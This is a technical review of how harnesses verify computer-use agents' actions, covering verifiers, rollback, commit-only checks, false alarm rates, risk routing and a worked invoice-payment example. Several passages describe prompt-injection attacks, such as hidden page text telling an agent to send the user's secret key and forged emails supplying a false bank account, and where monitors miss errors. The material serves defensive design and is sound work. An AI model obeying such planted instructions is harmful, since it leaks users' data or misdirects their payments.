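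Remote desktops limit the ways to check an action. Abrich ran 105 tests through a compressed Windows connection, where the harness could see only pixels. The harness never saved to the wrong record, but it stopped 40 runs needlessly, for reasons such as a blinking cursor or a shift of one or two pixels. A separate check of the database gave the correct answer in all 50 runs it judged. An operator who can get read-only access to the database behind an old application should use it, even if the agent has to work through the screen.

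Abrich's log records the weakest evidence behind any part of a run. This rule is sensible because "verified" in a report could otherwise mean a database check for one invoice and a green banner for the next.

### Verifiers that look for evidence

A fixed read-back works when the operator knows in advance what the agent will save and where. For other tasks, a second agent can decide where to look. Checking is often easier than doing: buying a book takes a search, an order and a payment, but confirming the purchase may take one look at the order page. Cui and colleagues built a verifier called VAGEN on this idea. It tries cheap evidence first:

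1. It reads the task, the final screenshot and a summary of what the agent did.
2. If these don't settle the question, it opens earlier screenshots of its choice.
3. If it still can't tell, it uses the machine itself, by running commands or by clicking through the application.

The summary leaves out the agent's plans and reasoning so that mistakes in them don't mislead the verifier. For a small, error-prone agent, leaving them out raised accuracy from 82.8 to 85.0 per cent, measured against the benchmark's scripts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it made hardly any difference.

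On runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN agreed with human judgement in 92.9 per cent of cases, compared with 84.7 per cent for the best judge that only read the recorded run. Of the runs VAGEN approved, 6 per cent had failed. Clicking through applications contributed more than running commands. VAGEN's accuracy against the scripts fell from 83.1 to 79.4 per cent without clicking, and to 82.0 per cent without commands.

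Gathering this evidence takes many steps. VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to check a run, compared with the 28.5 the agent took to do the work. A verifier that acts can also change what it is checking, for example by marking an email as read or accidentally saving a document it opened. Cui and colleagues tested a version that wasn't allowed to write files, delete them or change settings. It could check the same machine several times and take a majority vote, without restoring the machine between checks. An operator can enforce the same limit with a read-only account. The verifier reads the same emails and web pages as the agent, so a planted instruction could mislead it too.

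### Undoing a mistake

After a check finds an error, the chance of repairing it depends on the type of error. In tests by Bu and colleagues, agents completed 45.4 per cent of tasks after a typing error, but only 12.7 per cent after working on the wrong file, cells or slide.

The agent can correct a small mistake by pressing Escape, going back a page or using the program's undo command. An undo command goes to whichever window has the focus and may reverse someone else's change in a shared document. The harness should therefore compare the screen again after an undo, as after any other action.

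For larger mistakes, the harness can return the whole machine to an earlier snapshot. Cui and colleagues note that restoring a virtual machine takes time and storage, and that repeating the agent's actions from the start may not lead to the same state. Bu and colleagues repeated actions to recreate errors for their benchmark. They switched off automatic updates and notifications, but people still had to confirm that each repetition had worked.

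Abrich used a lighter method, a file system that keeps the old version of anything that changes. On 20 tasks designed to reveal misbehaviour, the harness restored files seven times, and the agent completed as many tasks as it did without the system. The test was small and covered only files on the agent's own machine.

| Action | What can reverse it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Typing in an unsent form | Undo, or typing again | Text that the page has already sent to its server |
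| Changing a local file | A snapshot or backup | The loss of good work done since the snapshot |
| Saving a wrong invoice | Correcting or cancelling the record | Payments or reports based on the wrong version |
| Making a payment | A refund, if the recipient or the bank agrees | Fees, delay or the whole loss |
| Sending a message | Nothing; the agent can only send a correction | The recipient has read it |

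Restoring a snapshot of the agent's machine can't recall a message that has already reached someone else's machine. It may also erase the local record that the message was sent, and the agent may then send it again. The harness should therefore keep its log of commit actions somewhere the rollback won't affect.

Abrich's system keeps such a log to recover from crashes. It writes "pending" before each commit action and "committed" once a read-back finds the result. After a restart, it looks up the pending items and skips any that are already complete. The first version of the paper reported that agents without this protection created duplicate records in 10 of 16 crash tests with one model and 11 of 16 with another. Abrich has since withdrawn the comparison because those agents couldn't see the page's text, so they often couldn't see the record they had already saved. When every agent could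 read the page, none created a duplicate in 32 tests, with or without the log.

In those tests the saved record appeared in a list, so the agent only had to check there. Abrich expects the log to matter when a save takes effect late, when two agents share a job, or when no list or search shows the record. A message sent through a web form that keeps no copy is an example of the last case. If the harness crashes just after the click, even the log shows only "pending", and someone may have to ask the recipient whether the message arrived before the agent tries again.

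## Choosing which steps to check

A harness that runs every check described so far at every step adds minutes to a long run, and each check adds its own false alarms. If a single alarm stops the run, even an agent that makes no mistakes may never finish.

### How false stops add up

A critic's false alarms add up over a run in the same way as a screenshot detector's. If the critic wrongly flags a share $e$ of acceptable steps and the harness stops at the first flag, a run of $T$ acceptable steps stops needlessly with probability

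$$1 - (1 - e)^T.$$

With $e = 0.05$ and $T = 25$, the probability of at least one checking error is 72 per cent. If the harness checks only two commit actions, the probability is $1 - 0.95^2$, or just under 10 per cent. Abrich uses this calculation to argue for checking only at commits, and says typical office workflows have 15 to 60 steps and one to three commits.

The formula again assumes that false alarms are independent, although they tend to cluster. In the extreme case, a critic flags either every step of a run or none, and 5 per cent of runs stop whether the harness checks two steps or 25. The expected number of false alarms per run is $Te$ whether or not they are independent, which gives 1.25 for 25 checks and 0.1 for two. Operators can avoid the assumption by counting how many of their own good runs contain at least one false alarm.

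Abrich tested the argument on 120 recorded desktop runs by Claude Opus 4.5, 63 successful and 57 failed. A visual critic at every step would have stopped all 63 successful runs. Using the visual check only at commits, with its threshold adjusted to each session, would have stopped 11 of them, but would have caught only 15 of the 57 failures. Checking fewer steps prevented most of the false stops, but the check was still limited by judging from one screenshot.

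### Silent errors and verified completions

Abrich's system, CommitJIT, leaves navigation unchecked. Before a commit, ordinary code checks the action against a table of policies and verifies where the entered values came from. Afterwards, the system reads back the saved result. If something doesn't match, the agent gets up to two attempts to repair it. If those fail, the system abstains and leaves the run for a person to judge.

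A run that the system marks as verified can be right or wrong, where "right" means that the agent completed the task without breaking a rule. The wrong ones are silent errors. As shares of all runs,

$$\text{verified completions} + \text{silent errors} + \text{abstentions} = 1.$$

A system that abstains on every run therefore has no silent errors, but it completes no work on its own. The table gives the number of runs in each group for four of Abrich's tests.

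| Test | Setup | Verified and right | Verified but wrong | Not verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-WebAgentBench, 44 runs | Agent alone | 2 (4.5%) | 42 (95.5%) | 0 |
| | With CommitJIT | 3 (6.8%) | 12 (27.3%) | 29 |
| Health administration, 52 runs | Agent alone | 20 (38.5%) | 32 (61.5%) | 0 |
| | With CommitJIT | 6 (11.5%) | 1 (1.9%) | 45 |
| Health administration, 135 runs without clinic policies | Agent alone | 9 (6.7%) | 44 (32.6%) | 82 |
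| | With CommitJIT | 5 (3.7%) | 24 (17.8%) | 106 |
| ERPBench (business software), 16 runs | Agent alone | 11 (68.8%) | 5 (31.3%) | 0 |
| | With CommitJIT | 13 (81.3%) | 0 | 3 |

On ST-WebAgentBench, silent errors fell by more than two thirds, but 12 of the 15 runs that CommitJIT verified were still wrong. All 29 runs on which it abstained had failed or broken a rule. This is only slightly better than picking runs at random, because 41 of the 44 runs had failed or broken a rule, and a random 29 would have included about 27 of them.

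In the 52 health-administration runs, the "verified" label was much more reliable, since six of the seven verified runs were right. But a person had to look at the other 45 runs, 17 of which were correct. If the system had chosen its seven runs at random, about four would have been wrong instead of one. Most of the drop from 32 silent errors to one therefore came from approving so few runs.

The 135-run test shows most clearly why the silent error rate can mislead when read alone. The share of verified runs that were right was about 17 per cent both with and without CommitJIT, so silent errors fell only because the system verified fewer runs.

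The method did best on ERPBench, with more verified completions and no silent errors, though with 16 tasks the fall in silent errors could be chance. Its results seem to depend on whether the system has something to check against. The 135-run test gave it no clinic policies, and it can't guess them. In a separate test on 50 insurance appeals, CommitJIT first learned the procedure from ten demonstrations. Silent errors fell from 62 to 2 per cent, but verified completions also fell, from 38 to 20 per cent. When the system could also ask a simulated operator short questions, verified completions recovered to 32 per cent, but silent errors rose to 10 per cent.

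Abrich also compared CommitJIT with a critic that checks every step, on eight shop-administration tasks. The step critic made 59 model calls and left three silent errors, while CommitJIT, which checks only commits, made 11 calls and left one. The agent completed none of the eight tasks in either setup, so CommitJIT's lower error count means that it passed two more failed runs to a person.

Abrich founded and heads the company that develops CommitJIT and sells services based on it. In version 2 of the paper, Abrich withdrew the crash result described earlier because the agents in the comparison couldn't see the page's text. A related result has the same flaw. When the server's reply got lost after a save, unprotected agents created duplicates in 9 of 48 runs and CommitJIT in none, but those agents also saw only buttons, fields and links. Abrich hasn't rerun that test and warns against crediting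 the difference to CommitJIT until someone does.

### Flags that don't stop the run

The 72 per cent figure depends on the harness stopping at the first flag. DeAction instead gives the agent feedback on the flagged step, and agents completed about as many ordinary tasks with DeAction as without it.

The same study also tested feedback from two less accurate critics, Task Shield and InferAct. Their published precision and recall imply that each flagged about two thirds of the acceptable steps on MisActBench. At that rate, a harness that stopped at every flag would have let only about one good run in 25 get past its first three steps. When Ning and colleagues had each critic give feedback to OpenCUA-72B instead, the agent completed 36.6 and 36.5 per cent of ordinary OSWorld tasks, compared with 39.0 per cent without a critic. The critics probably flagged fewer steps in ordinary work than on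 the benchmark, but stopping at every flag could still have caused many more failures than feedback did. The larger drawback of feedback was the added time, because each flag led to another proposal and another check.

A false alarm at a commit can still end the run, because the harness has to stop or ask a person if the critic also flags the last revision.

A harness can also check every step and control false alarms for the run as a whole. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) starts with a set of runs known to have succeeded. It records the highest suspicion score each run reached at any step, then sets the alarm threshold so that at most a chosen share of these runs would have exceeded it, with a margin for the limited sample. Because the threshold applies to the highest score in a run, a longer run doesn't have a higher false alarm rate than the operator chose. The scores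 within a run don't have to be independent, but new runs must resemble those in the set.

To be 95 per cent confident that at most 5 per cent of successful runs trigger an alarm, the operator needs at least 59 successful runs. For a limit of 1 per cent, it needs 299. A lower limit also raises the alarm threshold, so the monitor misses more failures. An alarm means that the run is likely to end badly but doesn't identify the action at fault, so it is better suited to calling a person to check a long run than to deciding whether to allow a particular payment.

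### What can go wrong before a commit

Checking commits alone is enough only if the harness can recognise them and no other action does lasting harm. *WebGuard* (2025) sorts actions on 193 websites into three levels of risk, and the lowest includes following links and typing a review without submitting it. *WebOperator* (2025) similarly treats navigation as safe, but it treats form submissions and changes to stored browser data as destructive. If a harness recognised nine in ten commits, it would leave at least one unchecked in about 19 per cent of runs with two commits.

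A harness that recognized every commit would still miss data that leaks through web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant an instruction that leads the agent to open an address on the attacker's site with private text added to the end. A page can also trigger such a request in the background, for example by loading an image. *Silent Egress* (2026) describes an attack in which a page's hidden description contains an instruction to "verify connectivity" by sending a request that includes the user's secret key. No form is submitted, so a harness that checks only commits never examines the request.

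A fairly lightweight check can stop many of these leaks. OpenAI compares the exact address with an index of public pages, built by a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, the agent can open it automatically, because it is unlikely to contain that user's secrets. Otherwise, the system warns the user or has the agent try another site. A list of trusted sites is weaker because a trusted site may redirect the browser to an attacker's. OpenAI applies the same protection to navigation in its Atlas browser. Pages inside a company's accounting system won't be in a public index, so an operator would need a separate rule for its own systems.

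An error can also begin long before the commit that makes it permanent. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CUADebug*, had people trace 204 failed OSWorld runs back to the earliest step that caused the failure. In 110 of them, the cause was a mistake in reasoning or control, such as a forgotten requirement or a wrong belief about progress. A commit check may detect a wrong result without showing where the agent first went wrong. On 144 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team's automatic debugger found the exact step in only 25 to 29 per cent, depending on the model it used, and came within two steps in 45 to 48 per cent.

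Knowing the cause makes repair much easier. When the researchers restarted failed runs just before the step that people had identified, the agent completed 13.9 per cent of them without a diagnosis and 31.9 per cent with one written by people. When a model provided both the diagnosis and the restart point, the agent completed 28.5 per cent. A commit check should therefore return more than "wrong amount". If the harness has logged which screen the amount came from, the agent can go back to that screen.

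Checking every step might not catch the original mistake either. The best critic tested by Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan judged 79.9 per cent of single actions correctly but prevented little of the damage in complete runs.

### Routing by risk or milestone

A harness can choose during the run which steps to check, instead of fixing them in advance. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly light model to score the risk of every proposed phone action. The harness carries out actions that score at or below a threshold. A slower model examines the rest and recommends asking the user, having the agent reconsider, or abandoning the task.

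To set the threshold $\tau$, the operator needs $n$ test actions labelled harmless or harmful. Let $s_i$ be the score of action $i$, and let $\ell_i$ be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 otherwise. The method chooses the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \le \tau]\right) \le \alpha.$$

The sum counts the harmful actions that the harness would have carried out automatically, and $\alpha$ is the limit on their share of all proposed actions. With 25 steps per run, a limit of 1 per cent allows an average of one harmful action in every four runs. If clearly fewer than 1 per cent of the agent's proposals are harmful, the method can meet that limit by carrying out every action automatically. An operator therefore has to set $\alpha$ well below the rate of harmful proposals, which requires a large set of test actions.

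On 150 harmless phone tasks, CORA intervened unnecessarily 0.42 per cent of the time. On 150 tasks designed to involve harm, it did so 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with 46.2 per cent for hand-written triggers. CORA therefore seems to interrupt mainly where there is some risk. On MobileRisk, another collection of phone tasks, its false alarm rate was 53.9 per cent, so the low figure may not carry over to other applications.

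Routing can also respond to how the task is going. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, let a small agent do most of the work while two light monitors read its recent reasoning and actions:

- The *stuck monitor* looks for repetition and lack of progress. When it raises an alarm, a larger model takes over.
- The *milestone monitor* looks for the completion of a meaningful part of the task. A stronger model then compares the current screen with the one at the last verified milestone, and checks whether the work in between still serves the user's request. If it doesn't, the larger model takes over.

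The milestone check addresses what Wei and colleagues call silent semantic drift, in which each action looks reasonable but the agent has already strayed from the task. The table gives OSWorld results for this routing, for checks at fixed intervals, and for each model working alone.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Small agent alone (EvoCUA-8B) | 43.3% | $0.022 |
| Large model alone (Kimi K2.5) | 60.1% | $0.132 |
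| Both, with checks at the best fixed interval | 55.1% | $0.07 |
| Both, routed by the two monitors | 58.2% | $0.051 |

On WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, a different pair of models completed 58.8 per cent of tasks with the monitors and 52.5 per cent with checks at fixed intervals. Those runs average only about ten steps, so a check every few steps can easily come too early or too late.

Wei and colleagues designed the method to save money, and measured completion and cost but not harm. In a test on held-out data, the stuck monitor detected 92 per cent of the stuck periods, and 91 per cent of its alarms were correct. The milestone monitor detected only 64.9 per cent of the milestones. A supervisor can use such a monitor to add a review midway through a long task, but shouldn't rely on it to detect a payment. The monitors also receive only the agent's own text, so they may miss the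 error when an agent confidently misreads the screen.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) offers a more general rule, that a check is worthwhile only if its result could change what the agent does next. The rule was developed for agents that rely on notes from earlier sessions. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark for agents that call functions, it cut the cost of checking by 33.9 per cent without letting any harmful actions through.

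The same reasoning can be applied to a click. Let $m$ be the chance that the action is wrong, $r$ the share of wrong actions the check catches, and $L$ the loss it then avoids. Let $c$ be the cost of the check, $f$ its false alarm rate and $d$ the cost of a false alarm. The check is worthwhile if

$$m\,r\,L > c + (1-m)\,f\,d.$$

If $m$ is 1 per cent and $r$ is 75 per cent, checking a click that might open the wrong menu and waste 30 seconds saves about 0.2 seconds on average, far less than the seven seconds a critic takes. At the same rates, checking a click that might send $1,840 to the wrong account saves $13.80 on average. That check costs about a cent in model usage and adds a few seconds of waiting.

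### An invoice in 25 steps

Suppose an agent finds invoice 2207 from Northfield, for $1,840, in a mailbox. It has to enter the invoice in the accounting system and pay it on the bank's website. The run takes 25 steps, two of which are commits: saving the record and confirming the transfer.

The comparison below covers three designs. In the first, a full critic judges every step and a person reviews each flag. In the second, the critic judges only the two commits. The third keeps the critic at the commits and adds checks that take little compute at every step. These checks test whether the address is allowed, whether the intended control is under the pointer, and whether the screen has changed. When one of them fails on an ordinary step, the harness cancels the action and gives the agent a new screenshot without asking a person.

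| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the full critic | 7.2 s per check | DeAction's average in live tests |
| False alarms from the full critic | 5% of acceptable steps | Assumed |
| Time for the cheap checks | 0.2 s per step | Assumed |
| False alarms from the cheap checks | 0.5% of acceptable steps | Assumed |
| Reading back a saved result | 10 s per commit | Assumed |
| Required approvals | One, for the transfer | Assumed |

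All three designs read back both results. If the critic flags the transfer, its warning appears in the approval prompt that the person would see anyway. The times exclude repeated steps and human response time.

| | Critic at every step | Critic at commits only | Cheap checks everywhere, critic at commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added time | 25 × 7.2 + 20 = 200 s | 2 × 7.2 + 20 ≈ 34 s | 25 × 0.2 + 2 × 7.2 + 20 ≈ 39 s |
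| Expected false alarms | 25 × 0.05 = 1.25 | 2 × 0.05 = 0.10 | 25 × 0.005 + 2 × 0.05 ≈ 0.23 |
| Expected prompts in a good run | 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2 | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 | 1 + 0.05 = 1.05 |
| What it misses | Mistakes that the critic shares with the agent | The same mistakes at commits, and any harm done before them | The same mistakes at commits, and earlier harm that breaks no fixed rule |

Adding the quick checks at the 23 other steps takes about five seconds more than checking only commits. Suppose that at step 6, a planted email leads the agent to open an attacker's web address with text from the mailbox added to the end. A critic run at every step would probably flag the request, and the address rule would block it. If only commits were checked, the text would be sent to the attacker, and the agent might then pay the invoice correctly.

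A false account number, like the one in the earlier approval prompt, is harder to catch. Suppose the agent takes it from a forged email at step 9 and types it into the bank's form at step 21. Both steps are normal parts of the task, so a critic that checks every step may still approve both. Comparing the number with Northfield's known account number, or checking a log of where it came from, would help more than another 23 calls to the same critic.

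The first design looks better if the critic's objections go to the agent instead of a person. The expected number of prompts then falls to about 1.05, assuming the agent resolves every flag on an ordinary step. DeAction's live tests averaged 28.1 seconds per step, so about 1.15 false alarms on the other 23 steps would add roughly 32 seconds. The total added time would be about 232 seconds, nearly six times that of the design with quick checks.

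That last design depends on the quick checks being accurate. If they also wrongly flagged 5 per cent of steps, the agent would face about 1.35 false alarms per run, more than with the full critic at every step. A quick verdict from a model is unlikely to be accurate enough. DeAction's fast check approved only 47.5 per cent of steps on ordinary OSWorld tasks and sent the rest for full analysis. A harness that cancelled every action the fast check didn't approve would cancel about 13 of the 25 steps. Plain comparisons, such as checking an address against a list or a button's name against the intended one, are better suited to this job.

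The difference in false alarms grows on longer runs. With the same assumed rates, a run of 318 steps with five commits would have about 16 false alarms if the full critic checked every step, but about two if lightweight checks ran on every step and the critic checked only the commits.
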